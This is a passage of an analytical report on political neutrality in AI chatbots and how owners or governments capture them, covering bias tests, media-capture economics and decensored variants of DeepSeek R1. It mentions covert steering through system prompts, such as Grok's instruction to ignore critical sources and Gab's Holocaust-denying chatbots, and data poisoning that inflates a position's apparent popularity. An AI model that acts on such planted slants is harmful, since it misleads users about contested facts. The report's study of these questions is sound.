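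OpenAI uses a related method. According to a summary by Briefly, its researchers wrote about 500 questions, with each topic in five versions ranging from emotionally charged conservative wording to the liberal equivalent. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article about the test, reports that the company looked for behaviour such as one-sided coverage, personal political opinions and echoing a user's heated language, but never defined "bias". Brookings criticises both OpenAI and Anthropic for a lack of transparency and notes that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce its test. The criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which has published its questions and its instructions to the grader.

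### Maximum equal approval

Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, lets the people on each side of a dispute judge the answer. A survey asks them whether it fairly includes their view alongside others. They can approve of the answer without agreeing with it or preferring it to one that takes their side. A good answer has the same approval rate on every side, and the best answer has the highest such rate. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and presents it as a numerical form of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors look for wording that all the main parties accept as an accurate account of their positions.

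Suppose a user asks whether a country should abolish the death penalty, and a developer surveys supporters and opponents about five possible answers. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Approval among people who would abolish it | Approval among people who would keep it | Lower of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Argues for abolition | 85% | 20% | 20% |
| B. Argues for keeping it | 25% | 80% | 25% |
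| C. States only that people disagree | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| D. Gives each side's main arguments | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| E. Adds evidence on deterrence and wrongful convictions to D | 74% | 66% | 66% |

A and B fail because each mainly satisfies its own side. C and D each have exactly equal approval rates on both sides, but few people on either side approve of C, so D wins under a strict reading of the definition. Both groups prefer E to D, though, and the strict reading would reject E only because one group likes it more than the other does. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Under that reading, the developer compares the last column and chooses E, which seems the better result.

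The outcome also depends on which groups the developer counts as sides. Suppose a third group would keep the death penalty only for terrorism, and only 40% of its members approve of E. If the developer counts this group, E's score falls from 66% to 40%, and an answer that gives the group's view more space may score higher. Stray wants to include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks a test can handle perhaps three to five groups. He calls the choice of groups a vulnerability because someone could plant text in the training data to make a position look more popular than it is. Governments that fill the web with state media may already be doing something similar.

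Developers can't run a survey for every question, so Stray proposes training a model on survey results to predict how each side would respond, as developers already do with the preferences of human raters. On very bitter subjects, even the best answer may get little approval, because people committed to a side tend to see careful reporting as hostile. Stray suggests that only 20% of each side might approve of the best answer to a question about genocide in Gaza.

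This standard clearly protects against owner capture better than a company's own judgment of fairness does. An owner who wanted a model to favour one party would have to win the approval of that party's opponents, or rig the survey. The standard is weaker against a government that punishes dissent. People who can't safely disagree with their government may not tell a pollster the truth, and the survey would then show broad approval for the official view.

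### Can any model be neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, for several reasons. A commitment to neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. No position on the political spectrum is neutral, not even a moderate one. Silence isn't neutral either, since inaction tends to help whichever side is already stronger. And nobody can fully verify neutrality, because effects are too uncertain to measure and outsiders can't see intentions.

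Models learn from text and ratings that reflect the biases of the people who produced them. They also produce answers partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues propose that developers approximate neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that it "can be a matter of degree". Each approximation has trade-offs for developers to weigh. Refusal is safe but unhelpful, while presenting every reasonable view is informative but long, and it may give weak claims more credit than they deserve. To show that the degree of neutrality can be measured, they asked four models questions about political opinions. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek R1 took a side without labelling its bias in about 21% of answers and Llama 3.3 in about 8%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including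 its own, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers only 75% of the time, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

A rule against capture can work without anyone finding a perfectly neutral answer. A tester only has to show that a model treats one side worse than the other, or that its answers changed after its owner complained. Hidden intentions are also less of a problem when the steering is in a system prompt. The instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was good evidence of its purpose, whatever the employee who wrote it had in mind.

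A more serious problem is that even-handedness can conflict with the truth. When a user asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Hitler or Musk's memes had harmed society more, it answered that both were bad and that each person should decide, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. Google soon fixed this, but a government could exploit the same weakness. If a state denies that its army killed protesters, a model that treats every dispute as having two respectable sides will give the denial as much space as the evidence. Anthropic's instruction to state settled facts plainly would prevent this, as long as whoever decides what is settled doesn't answer to that government.

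### When the owner writes the rule

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own rules and can change them. OpenAI's first Model Spec included the guideline "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). The 2025 edition introduced "Seek the truth together", which is a different aim because finding the truth sometimes requires people to change their minds. The revision was probably an improvement. Stray argues that a model trained never to change anyone's opinion would have to withhold good arguments or even lie. But OpenAI could just as easily have replaced the guideline with a worse one.

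Anthropic's wording also varies between models. Its prompt for another model, published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and dated 1 September 2026, contains the general rules on even-handedness but not the later paragraphs about candidates and voting. Anthropic publishes both versions with dates, so anyone can compare them, and a change that favoured one party would be hard to hide there. But Willison found that Claude could describe instructions that don't appear on Anthropic's page, and concluded that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished. An owner could slant a model through unpublished instructions or post-training without changing the public rule.

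A neutrality rule therefore constrains an owner mainly when others can prove a violation. Tests of a model's answers have the advantage that they can detect a slant whether it comes from training data, raters, a prompt or a filter. But they can only detect slants that somebody thought to test for.

A company can also follow its rule sincerely and still adjust it to please those in power. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's neutrality work this way, citing a trait about respecting traditional values and institutions. Anthropic published the work in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The timing suggests that political pressure affected what the company publicised. It is weaker evidence that pressure changed the training, because Anthropic states that it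 had used such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office.

### When a government defines neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings points out that the order's broad description of ideological bias includes "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

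The principle of mirrored requests also applies to the order itself. A neutral definition would still make sense with left and right swapped, but this list names ideas associated with one side and no equivalent ideas from the other. Some of the listed terms are also subjects of ordinary research. To qualify as neutral, a cautious supplier might train its model to avoid evidence about unconscious bias, which would make the model less neutral.

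The order covers only what the government buys, not what companies offer the public. It also allows ideological judgments that a user has asked for or can readily see, and lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to obtain documentation from suppliers. Disclosure is the most useful part for outsiders, if agencies publish what they receive. Enforcement is the risk, because the government that wrote the definition also decides whether a supplier has met it and can end the contract.

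Federal pressure had little visible effect on the best-known chatbots in 2025. When Brookings compared its quiz results with earlier ones, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, and its owner had reasons for that apart from federal pressure. Political quizzes are a crude measure, and Brookings ran them before the budget office issued its guidance. The result therefore shows only that the order didn't quickly change the rest of the market.

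A law requiring neutrality from every model would reach much further, but American courts would probably strike it down. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told a Hoover Institution meeting in March 2025 that such a law would likely violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That protection stops a government from imposing its idea of balance, but it also leaves a private owner free to slant a model.

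European regulators have more room to act. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned voters that chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" as a source of voting advice. *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) reports that the Authority named systems from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, suggested that their advice might breach the European Union's AI Act, and passed its findings to the European Commission. The Authority reported that in more than half of its tests, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the user had asked.

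Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who work at a free-speech think tank, see the same danger in this warning as in Trump's order. They argue that Europeans read partisan newspapers, so it is unclear why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard. They also question how anyone would measure neutrality without bias. They warn that the AI Act's duty to reduce "systemic risks" is vague enough for a less liberal government to misuse. They would rather have many different models than balance required by the government.

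Their warning about vague law is convincing, but the comparison with newspapers is less so. Readers of a partisan paper usually know its politics, whereas a voter who describes her views to a chatbot and asks which party fits them expects an accurate match. Testers can also check this task fairly objectively by entering a party's own positions and seeing whether the chatbot names that party. The Dutch complaint was mainly about errors of this sort, and the Authority issued a warning without telling companies which opinions their models should avoid. A government can less easily abuse a neutrality rule that covers a narrow task with a checkable answer than one that covers "ideology" in general.

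### Balance rules in broadcasting

The United States has already tried a neutrality rule on broadcasters. Under the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and to present contrasting views on them. The main justification was that only a limited number of stations could broadcast, so listeners couldn't rely on the market to bring them every side of an argument. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* in 1969. It also fits AI if a few companies supply most of the answers, although cost and market power would limit the number of suppliers, not a shortage of frequencies.

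According to *AI's Political Architecture*, critics of the doctrine complained that stations avoided controversy altogether, because a programme on a disputed subject could oblige them to give time to everyone who disagreed. Chatbots can avoid controversy even more easily by refusing to answer. A rule that punishes slanted answers but not refusals would encourage more developers to make their models refuse, as Gemini did in the Brookings test.

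Politicians also used the doctrine against their opponents. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, documented in the 1970s how people working for the Kennedy administration and the Democratic Party organised fairness complaints against right-wing radio programmes. They hoped that demands for free reply time would make the programmes too expensive to carry. The rule favoured neither party, but the people who enforced it or organised complaints could choose their targets. A government could do the same with AI by investigating only the models whose answers were critical of it.

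The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, with President Reagan's support, arguing that new technology had given Americans many sources of news. Openly partisan talk radio and cable news grew in the following years. Repeal made this easier for radio stations, but it can't explain the whole change, because cable channels and websites don't need a broadcasting licence. The history suggests that a balance rule loses much of its effect once people can get news from sources the rule doesn't cover. A rule for chatbots would have the same problem if it covered only the largest providers.

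Public broadcasters have stricter duties, which usually come with public money. The BBC's Royal Charter requires it to provide impartial news, and the media regulator Ofcom enforces impartiality standards. In the United States, the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 called for objectivity and balance in publicly funded programmes on controversial subjects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for NPR and PBS, arguing that their coverage was biased, and Congress withdrew the money that July. Whether or not the complaint was fair, the duty of balance gave the broadcasters' opponents a respectable reason to cut their funding and did little to protect them.

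### Making the rule harder to change

Defenders of per-model neutrality can answer that a government needn't impose the rule, because companies have a commercial reason to adopt one voluntarily. In the survey behind *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted. Newspapers offer a precedent. In 1870 almost 90% of the American urban dailies that covered politics advertised a link to a party. In the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, many began to compete on neutral facts, though no law required them to. However, a voluntary rule is weakest against an owner who cares more about influence than profit.

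Outside auditors could address the problem of companies evaluating their own models. *AI's Political Architecture* proposes that independent organisations verify what companies publish about their models and that ordinary Americans rate the answers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it was working with three outside groups on a review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. One of them, The Future of Free Speech, is the think tank where Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt criticised the Dutch warning, so at least one reviewer is openly sceptical of official neutrality rules. But Anthropic invited these groups, and an owner who wanted to steer the answers would not invite any. An audit protects users much better if the owner can't cancel it or choose the questions.

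A charter or contract can provide some of that permanence. The BBC's charter lasts about ten years, so a government that dislikes the BBC's coverage can't easily change the broadcaster's duties before renewal, though it can press for changes then. An AI company could likewise write neutrality into its founding documents and require independent trustees to approve any change. This adds little protection if the owner can appoint the trustees or outvote them.

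Contracts let customers enforce a neutrality rule. A school system or a newspaper could require a provider to publish its full system prompt, pass an agreed test of mirrored requests, and give notice before changing the prompt or the model. If the provider slanted the model's answers, the customer could sue or leave. Most people who use a free chatbot have no such power, because the provider wrote the only contract they have and can usually change it.

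## Does a larger number of providers make capture harder?

People who use a free chatbot can switch to another one, even though they can't renegotiate the provider's terms. Supporters of model pluralism want to protect users through this choice, by keeping many models under separate control so that no owner or government can steer them all. Whether having more providers is enough to prevent capture depends on how much it costs to capture each additional one. Economists studied that question for newspapers and television before chatbots existed.

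### The case for many providers

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that pluralism "diffuses control" and so makes it harder for any one authority or company to use AI for political ends. They want European regulators to promote models that reflect different cultures and assumptions, including open-source models that developers outside the largest companies can adapt. They warn about state power over content, citing a Turkish court that partly blocked Grok in July 2025 after finding that it had insulted religious values, President Erdoğan and the founder of modern Turkey. The case also shows a weakness in their proposal, because a court could block several chatbots in the same way.

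*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) makes a more cautious case about models that systematically favour some social, cultural or political perspectives, which can happen even when every statement is accurate. Kuenzler gives an example in an article republished by the technology site Stuff. An environmental activist who asks a model about a climate law might get the answer that it does too little, while a business owner who asks the same model might get the answer that it costs too much. A regulator looking for false or illegal content would find nothing wrong with either answer. Kuenzler traces the problem to the structure of the market, because when a handful of developers supply most of the answers, small differences in how models behave can distort public debate.

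Kuenzler and Schmid argue that concentration also helps governments, because officials can press a few influential companies to promote an agenda. They say low barriers to entry would dilute each company's influence, but they don't expect competition to remove bias, and they accept that some new suppliers may act in bad faith. They therefore propose combining competition with regulation and giving users a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate the results. Regulation and user input matter because companies that compete only for attention may give people agreeable answers instead of accurate ones.

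Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the United Nations' Open Source Week that people need many different AI assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He thinks that every AI system is biased, so he would rather offer people a wide choice than look for a neutral model. Maddyness, a start-up news site, reports that he made the same comparison at the VivaTech conference in Paris.

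Most countries can't afford to build a leading model, so LeCun proposes that they share the work. He helps direct Project Tapestry, whose participants would train one open model together, exchanging parameters but not data. Anyone could then adapt the model to a language, a culture or a political outlook. On the website of the AI Alliance, the non-profit behind the project, he writes that AI shouldn't be in the hands of "a handful of private entities". But the resulting assistants would all be built on the same model, so a slant in it could reach all of them.

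### What it costs to silence every outlet

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) calculates how much harder capture becomes as the number of news outlets grows, which these advocates don't do for AI providers. In its model, journalists may find proof that the government is bad, and voters will re-elect the government unless they see that proof. Before the outlets publish, the government can offer each one a payment to keep quiet. The payment might be a bribe or a new regulation that benefits another company with the same owner.

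The result depends on four quantities:

- *n* is the number of outlets, all of which have the proof.
- *a* is the audience revenue that the story would bring to an outlet that published it alone. If *m* outlets publish, each earns *a*/*m*.
- *τ* is what it costs the government to give an outlet one unit of benefit. It is high where laws and courts make favours hard to arrange.
- *r* is the value to the government of staying in office.

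Suppose every outlet has agreed to stay silent. An outlet that broke the agreement would be the only one with the story, so it would earn the whole of *a*. It will therefore refuse any offer worth less than *a*. Every other outlet can reason in the same way, and the government has to pay each of them as if it were a monopolist. An offer worth *a* costs the government *τa*, and silencing the industry costs *nτa*. Capture pays only while

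nτa ≤ r

The protection comes entirely from each outlet's temptation to publish while the others stay silent. If the government had to pay each outlet only what it would earn when all of them published, it would pay *τa*/*n* to each and *τa* in total, regardless of the number of outlets. The government also cannot save money by leaving one outlet unpaid, because in this model a single honest outlet informs every voter.

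If staying in office is worth *r* = 100 to the government, and *τ* = 2 and *a* = 10, then each outlet costs *τa* = 20 to buy. Four outlets cost 80, so the government buys them. Five cost 100, so buying them leaves the government no better off. Six cost 120, which is more than staying in office is worth, so the government lets them publish.

Making outlets more independent can work in place of adding more of them. If stricter rules on favours raised *τ* from 2 to 4, three outlets would cost 120 to capture and would be safe. Besley and Prat expect *τ* to be lowest for state-owned media, and low for outlets whose owners have other businesses that a government can help. They expect it to be higher when an outlet has many shareholders or a foreign owner. They also let outlets decide whether to enter the market, and find that high start-up costs make capture more likely because audience revenue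 can then support fewer outlets.

### When more outlets make capture cheaper

*The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) reaches a less reassuring result by changing two of these assumptions. In its model, only a fraction *α* of voters look for political news, and they find the story if any outlet carries it. Everyone else chooses an outlet for its sport or gossip and learns of the story only if that outlet reports it. The government wins if at least half the voters remain uninformed. When fewer than half of voters look for political news, the government can leave some outlets free and still win, provided the market has enough outlets.

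The other change concerns profits, which equal an outlet's audience raised to the power *δ*. Doubling the audience doubles profits if *δ* is 1 and quadruples them if *δ* is 2. Trombetta and Rossignoli show that values above 1 can arise when outlets sell advertising space as well as news.

Let *s* be the number of outlets the government must silence and *f* the number it can leave free. The total cost of capture, *K*, is then

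K = s × [(α/(f + 1) + (1 − α)/n)^δ − ((1 − α)/n)^δ]

The expression in square brackets is the bribe for one outlet. It equals the profit the outlet would make if it published and shared the interested voters with the *f* free outlets, minus its profit from staying silent.

Suppose *α* = 0.4, *δ* = 2 and the value of office is 1. With five outlets, a single free one would inform 52% of voters, made up of the 40% who look for political news and a fifth of the rest. That is too many, so the government must silence all five. An outlet that reported the news while the other four stayed silent would have an audience of 0.52 instead of 0.12, so each bribe must be 0.52² − 0.12² = 0.256. Five bribes would cost 1.28, which is more than office is worth, so the media stay free.

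With six outlets, one free outlet informs only 50% of voters, and in this model the government survives a tie, so it needs to silence only the other five. If one of those five published, it would share the interested voters with the free outlet, and its audience would be 0.3 instead of 0.1. Each bribe therefore falls to 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08 and the total to 0.40, which the government can easily afford.

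| Outlets | Outlets to silence | Bribe for each | Total cost | Does capture pay? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.320 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0.256 | 1.28 | No |
| 6 | 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 12 | 10 | 0.031 | 0.31 | Yes |

The result for six outlets depends on the tie, but with seven outlets capture costs only 0.45 even without a tie. Trombetta and Rossignoli prove that whenever *δ* is above 1 and interested voters are a minority, the cost of capture falls towards zero as the number of outlets grows.

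In the ordinary case, where profits are proportional to audience (*δ* = 1), their formula implies that capture costs 2.0 with five outlets and 1.0 with six, if the other numbers are unchanged. The cost never rises above 2.0, however many outlets there are. Once a government can tolerate a few free outlets, adding more eventually stops helping to prevent capture, even without the steeper profits. The cost grows without limit only when *δ* is below 1.

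### What Peru's secret police paid

Peru's government left a rare record of its bribes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts, contracts and videotapes of Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. Montesinos paid television channels more than $3 million a month, compared with less than $300,000 for the opposition politicians who gave Fujimori a majority and about $250,000 for judges, though the figure for judges is partly a guess. Channel 2 signed a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired in return for $500,000 a month.

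McMillan and Zoido explain the difference much as Besley and Prat would. Fujimori was ten votes short of a majority in Congress and could get them from almost any ten opposition members, so none of them could demand much. Montesinos needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him. The channels may also have cost more because their owners were richer than judges and because television reached the voters who could remove the government.

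Montesinos also left some outlets free, which is consistent with Trombetta and Rossignoli's model. He ignored the ones with small audiences, but in a version of the model with outlets of unequal size, a government does better to capture many small outlets than a few big ones. He dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and said that *La República*, with 20,000, could do as it liked. He also didn't bribe *El Comercio*'s cable station, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000, Channel N repeatedly showed a tape of Montesinos bribing a congressman. The larger channels then broadcast it too, and the government collapsed.

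The collapse supports Besley and Prat's claim that one honest outlet can be enough, but Channel N needed the larger channels to reach most of the country, and it had a videotape, which is much harder to dismiss than a reporter's word. *El Comercio* was financially sound, while the bribed channels were heavily in debt, which fits Trombetta and Rossignoli's view that financially weak media are cheaper to buy.

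Comparisons between countries also link concentration to weaker accountability. Besley and Prat examined 88 countries and called a newspaper market concentrated if five titles had more than 75% of it. In countries with concentrated markets, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, against 5.3 elsewhere, and corruption was 1.16 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, because a long-serving leader has had more opportunity to close or buy newspapers.

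Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio found that the arrival of a newspaper in Italian towns made the sitting politician more likely to win re-election. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite this as evidence that competition can help capture. But the result also fits a point made by Besley and Prat, that a watchful press can make politicians behave better, which gives voters less reason to remove them.

The evidence that competition weakens outlets financially is stronger. In a study of French local newspapers, Julia Cagé found that a new competitor reduced an existing paper's circulation by nearly 20% and its revenue by about 40%. The share of hard news fell by 9% to 13%. By contrast, American newspapers in the late nineteenth century covered scandals with less partisan bias when they faced more competition, although researchers couldn't tell whether politicians had caused the bias. On balance, competition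 appears to make capture harder if the competitors can support themselves; otherwise, the benefit is doubtful.

### Would a free model inform everyone?

Both theories of capture concern only the press, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. The assumption least likely to hold for AI is that one honest outlet informs every voter. People who never buy a newspaper may still see a scandal on its front page, but a chatbot answers privately and only when somebody asks. If one model describes a massacre accurately and nine leave it out, users of the other nine have no front page where they might see the accurate account.

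This also lowers the amount a government must pay to silence a provider. A newspaper gains readers from a scoop because people can see the scoop. A provider that answers honestly where its rivals evade will gain fewer users, since the rivals' users don't know that their answers leave something out. In the numerical example, suppose that honesty is worth 2 to a provider instead of 10. Capturing each provider then costs the government 4, so it can afford to capture 25 instead of 5.

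But a slanted model is easier to expose than a newspaper that suppresses stories, because outsiders can't see what was suppressed. Anyone can ask ten models the same question and compare the answers, which is how researchers and journalists caught both Grok and the Chinese models. An uncaptured model can therefore protect people who never use it, if somebody publishes the comparison where they will see it. This resembles what Channel N did more than what Besley and Prat assume. Comparison works best on questions where the evidence is public.

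### Do opposite slants cancel out?

Besley and Prat also assume that outlets can suppress news but can't invent it. Language models can easily invent it. One Chinese model, for example, called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. A user who gets different answers from two models has to work out which is false, and a third slanted model may only add to the confusion.

*Competitive Media Capture* (Alonso and Padró i Miquel, 2022) studies a market in which captured outlets can publish anything. Two lobbies with opposite aims each try to capture several outlets. Viewers know that an outlet may be captured, so they distrust any message that strongly favours either side, even when it is true. Extreme claims become more common, and people learn less than they would from honest outlets. The lobbies may also concentrate on different outlets, so initially identical outlets become slanted in opposite directions.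 By analogy, a pro-Washington model and a pro-Beijing model would make the market look diverse without giving users an accurate account of Taiwan.

A more hopeful result comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, who write about AI providers directly. They imagine a doctor who consults several models, each from a company that wants to sell its own drug. If *q* is the benefit to the patient, model *i* values a prescription at *q*, plus a bonus *b* if the drug is its own. With *k* companies and one drug each, the average of the models' values is

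q + b/k

The term *b*/*k* is the same whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the companies' biases cancel and only the patient's benefit affects the choice. More generally, Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted average of the providers' interests is close to the user's, and some further assumptions hold, competition can serve the user about as well as a single model with exactly the user's interests. In most of their simulations, adding just a second provider made the user significantly better off.

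The condition fails if every bias points the same way. If all the companies favoured the same drug, the bonus for that drug would remain in any weighted average. A national law that makes every model defend the government has the same effect, and biases from shared training data could have it too.

Even when the biases differ, users may not be able to benefit from the differences. Collina and colleagues tested their condition with 100 variants of one prompt, treating each as a separate AI system. On ethical questions, the best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single variant. But on film ratings, a simple average did worse than the best single variant. Averaging the answers of several chatbots is therefore unreliable, and ordinary users can't calculate the right weights.

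In another version of the theory, the user tests all the models and keeps the best one, which forces providers to compete on how well they serve the user. This is realistic for a hospital that can compare how patients recover, but much less so for someone who asks about a protest in a distant country and cannot independently check the reply.

### One law for every provider

In both models of capture, the government buys outlets one at a time. The last honest outlet can profit from being the only one, so the government has to offer a bribe that matches that profit. A law applies to all the providers in a country at once. The regulator can fine or shut down a provider that stays honest, which removes the profit from honesty, so the government doesn't have to offer a matching bribe.

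Write *L* for the cost of passing and defending the law and *c* for the cost of supervising one provider. Capture then pays while

L + nc ≤ r

If *r* is 100 as before, *L* is 30 and *c* is 0.5, the government can control up to 140 providers. With bribes at 20 each, it could bribe only five. These numbers are invented, but *c* is probably small in practice, because a regulator can make companies pay for their own compliance. China has many registered AI services, but they must all follow the same content rules, and the market is still subject to state censorship.

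The cost *L* can be high where courts and the press are still partly free. Before Montesinos controlled Channel 2, its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, let it investigate the intelligence service. Ivcher later said that he refused a $19 million bribe. The government then took away his Peruvian citizenship, which barred him from owning a television channel, and a compliant judge handed control to the minority shareholders. McMillan and Zoido report that Fujimori faced protests in Lima as a result, along with a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives and a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, from whose jurisdiction he withdrew Peru.

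Governments can also influence many providers at once through the sources the providers' models use. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) covers 77 countries and seven AI systems, and finds that the systems don't favour state-controlled outlets when they cite news. This finding applies only to cited sources, though, and a model can also learn from state media during pretraining without citing it.

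Pluralism therefore protects people better from their government when the providers answer to different governments. Ten companies under one censorship law may offer less protection than three in three countries, if users can reach the foreign ones. Foreign providers also usually have less to gain from the local government, which implies a higher *τ* in Besley and Prat's model. A provider with large local interests is easier to influence, and several leading AI developers belong to groups with other businesses that governments license, investigate or buy from.

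### An owner who wants the slant

Besley and Prat assume that media outlets care only about money and have no political views. This assumption helps them explain how a government persuades reluctant companies, but it doesn't describe an owner such as Musk, who wanted to change Grok's answers and could order the change himself.

Counting providers overstates the protection when some of their owners share the government's aims. If an owner values the slant at *v*, staying silent means giving up only *a* − *v*, so the government's price falls from *τa* to *τ*(*a* − *v*), and to nothing if *v* is at least as large as *a*. In the earlier example, buying the silence of all six providers cost 120, which was more than the government could afford. If two of the six owners already agree with the government and will stay silent unpaid, the other four cost 80, which it can afford.

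An owner acting alone can slant a model without paying anyone, though it may lose customers. More competitors may increase that loss if dissatisfied users leave, but they can't stop the owner from changing the model. They mainly limit how many people the slant reaches. If ten models had equal audiences, one captured model would reach a tenth of users, although the actual market is far less even. To control all ten, an owner would have to buy the other nine, and the last independent company could demand a very high price for the same reason that the last honest newspaper can in Besley and Prat's model.

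New providers can also add new slants. Besley and Prat warn that their result may reverse, with more outlets leading to more bias, when the bias comes from reporters' ideology or from readers who want their beliefs confirmed. Collina and colleagues cite a 2024 *Wired* report that the social network Gab had instructed its chatbots to deny the Holocaust. Gab's entry increased the number of independently controlled chatbots, but people who relied on its chatbots for history were worse informed.

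## Can a captured model be repaired when its weights are public?

If a captured model is open-weight, an outsider can retrain it to answer more honestly and publish the decensored variant, for far less than it would cost to pretrain a new model. DeepSeek R1 is the best-documented case, and American companies had published two such variants of it by the end of April 2025.

### What R1 knew but left out

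Retraining can bring out facts that a model has learned but suppresses, while any facts it never learned must come from another source. R1 seems to have learned a good deal of what it leaves out. It writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two on 99 heavily censored topics, including the Hong Kong protests and criticism of Xi Jinping. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained many more keywords related to the question than the answer did. Part of the difference may be harmless, because models often restate the question while reasoning. But when a model names an event in its reasoning and omits it from the answer, a gap in what it learned can't alone explain the omission.

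*R1dacted* supports the same conclusion. It tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in training R1, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. Choosing prompts that R1 censors was bound to make V3 look better, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that DeepSeek introduced much of R1's censorship in post-training, the stage that outsiders can most easily repeat.

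### R1 1776

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025. The company's experts listed about 300 censored topics, and it used the list to build a multilingual classifier that detects text on those topics. It then ran the classifier over questions that people had asked. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying that it kept only questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence and that users had explicitly allowed the company to use. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* puts the number of these questions at 40,000. Perplexity paired them with new answers and post-trained R1 on the pairs.

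The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that writing those answers was one of the hardest parts. Perplexity hasn't disclosed where they came from, which is a serious omission because they taught the model what to write about 300 disputed subjects. Outsiders can test R1 1776 for a slant of its own, but they can't inspect the answers that would have caused it.

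Perplexity used its set of more than 1,000 test examples to measure how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised reply. It reported that R1 1776 now dealt fully with the censored topics and matched the original R1 in mathematics and reasoning. Microsoft later tested both models and mostly agreed, but it found that the repair had damaged an ability unrelated to politics, as R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematical problems written in Chinese.

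*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a 2025 study of ways to find out what a model refuses to discuss, compares two copies of a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. One copy stored each parameter in 16 bits. The other used 8 bits, a common form of compression that halves the memory a model needs and makes it cheaper to run. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, and the full copy refused none. When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy left its reasoning blank and replied that it could not answer, while the full copy started to explain the protests and the crackdown.

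Perplexity's own service for developers showed similar censorship. One of the company's engineers confirmed that the service was running the compressed copy, although Perplexity had evaluated the full model during development. Customers who paid for a decensored model were therefore getting one that still refused questions.

A plausible explanation is that retraining changes most parameters only slightly, and rounding them to fewer bits can erase such small changes. If so, the retraining mostly masked the original refusals rather than removing them. Anyone who relies on a decensored variant should test the exact copy that users will get, since nearly every provider has a financial reason to compress models this way.

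### Microsoft's version

Microsoft (2025) followed in April with MAI-DS-R1. It used much more material than Perplexity had: about 350,000 examples in many languages on topics where users had reported bias, and another 110,000 from a public dataset that teaches models when to refuse harmful requests. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the page that accompanies the model, gives results for 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 blocks. MAI-DS-R1 and R1 1776 each answered 99.3% of them. (The page actually has "blocked 99.3%", which must be a slip, because Microsoft presents the figure as a success.)

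Microsoft also scored how well each reply addressed the question on a scale from 0 to 4, and its model did better than Perplexity's. Neither measure would detect a captured answer that is fluent and on topic. A model that answered a question about Xinjiang with three paragraphs of official policy would count as having responded, and might score well for relevance. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may retain biases from R1.

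A decensored variant also needs somebody to run it. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so nearly all users would depend on a company with the right servers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many providers, lists no provider on its *MAI DS R1* page as having served that variant since 12 December 2025, eight months after its release. The variant's weights are still public.

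### The Qwen variants of 2026

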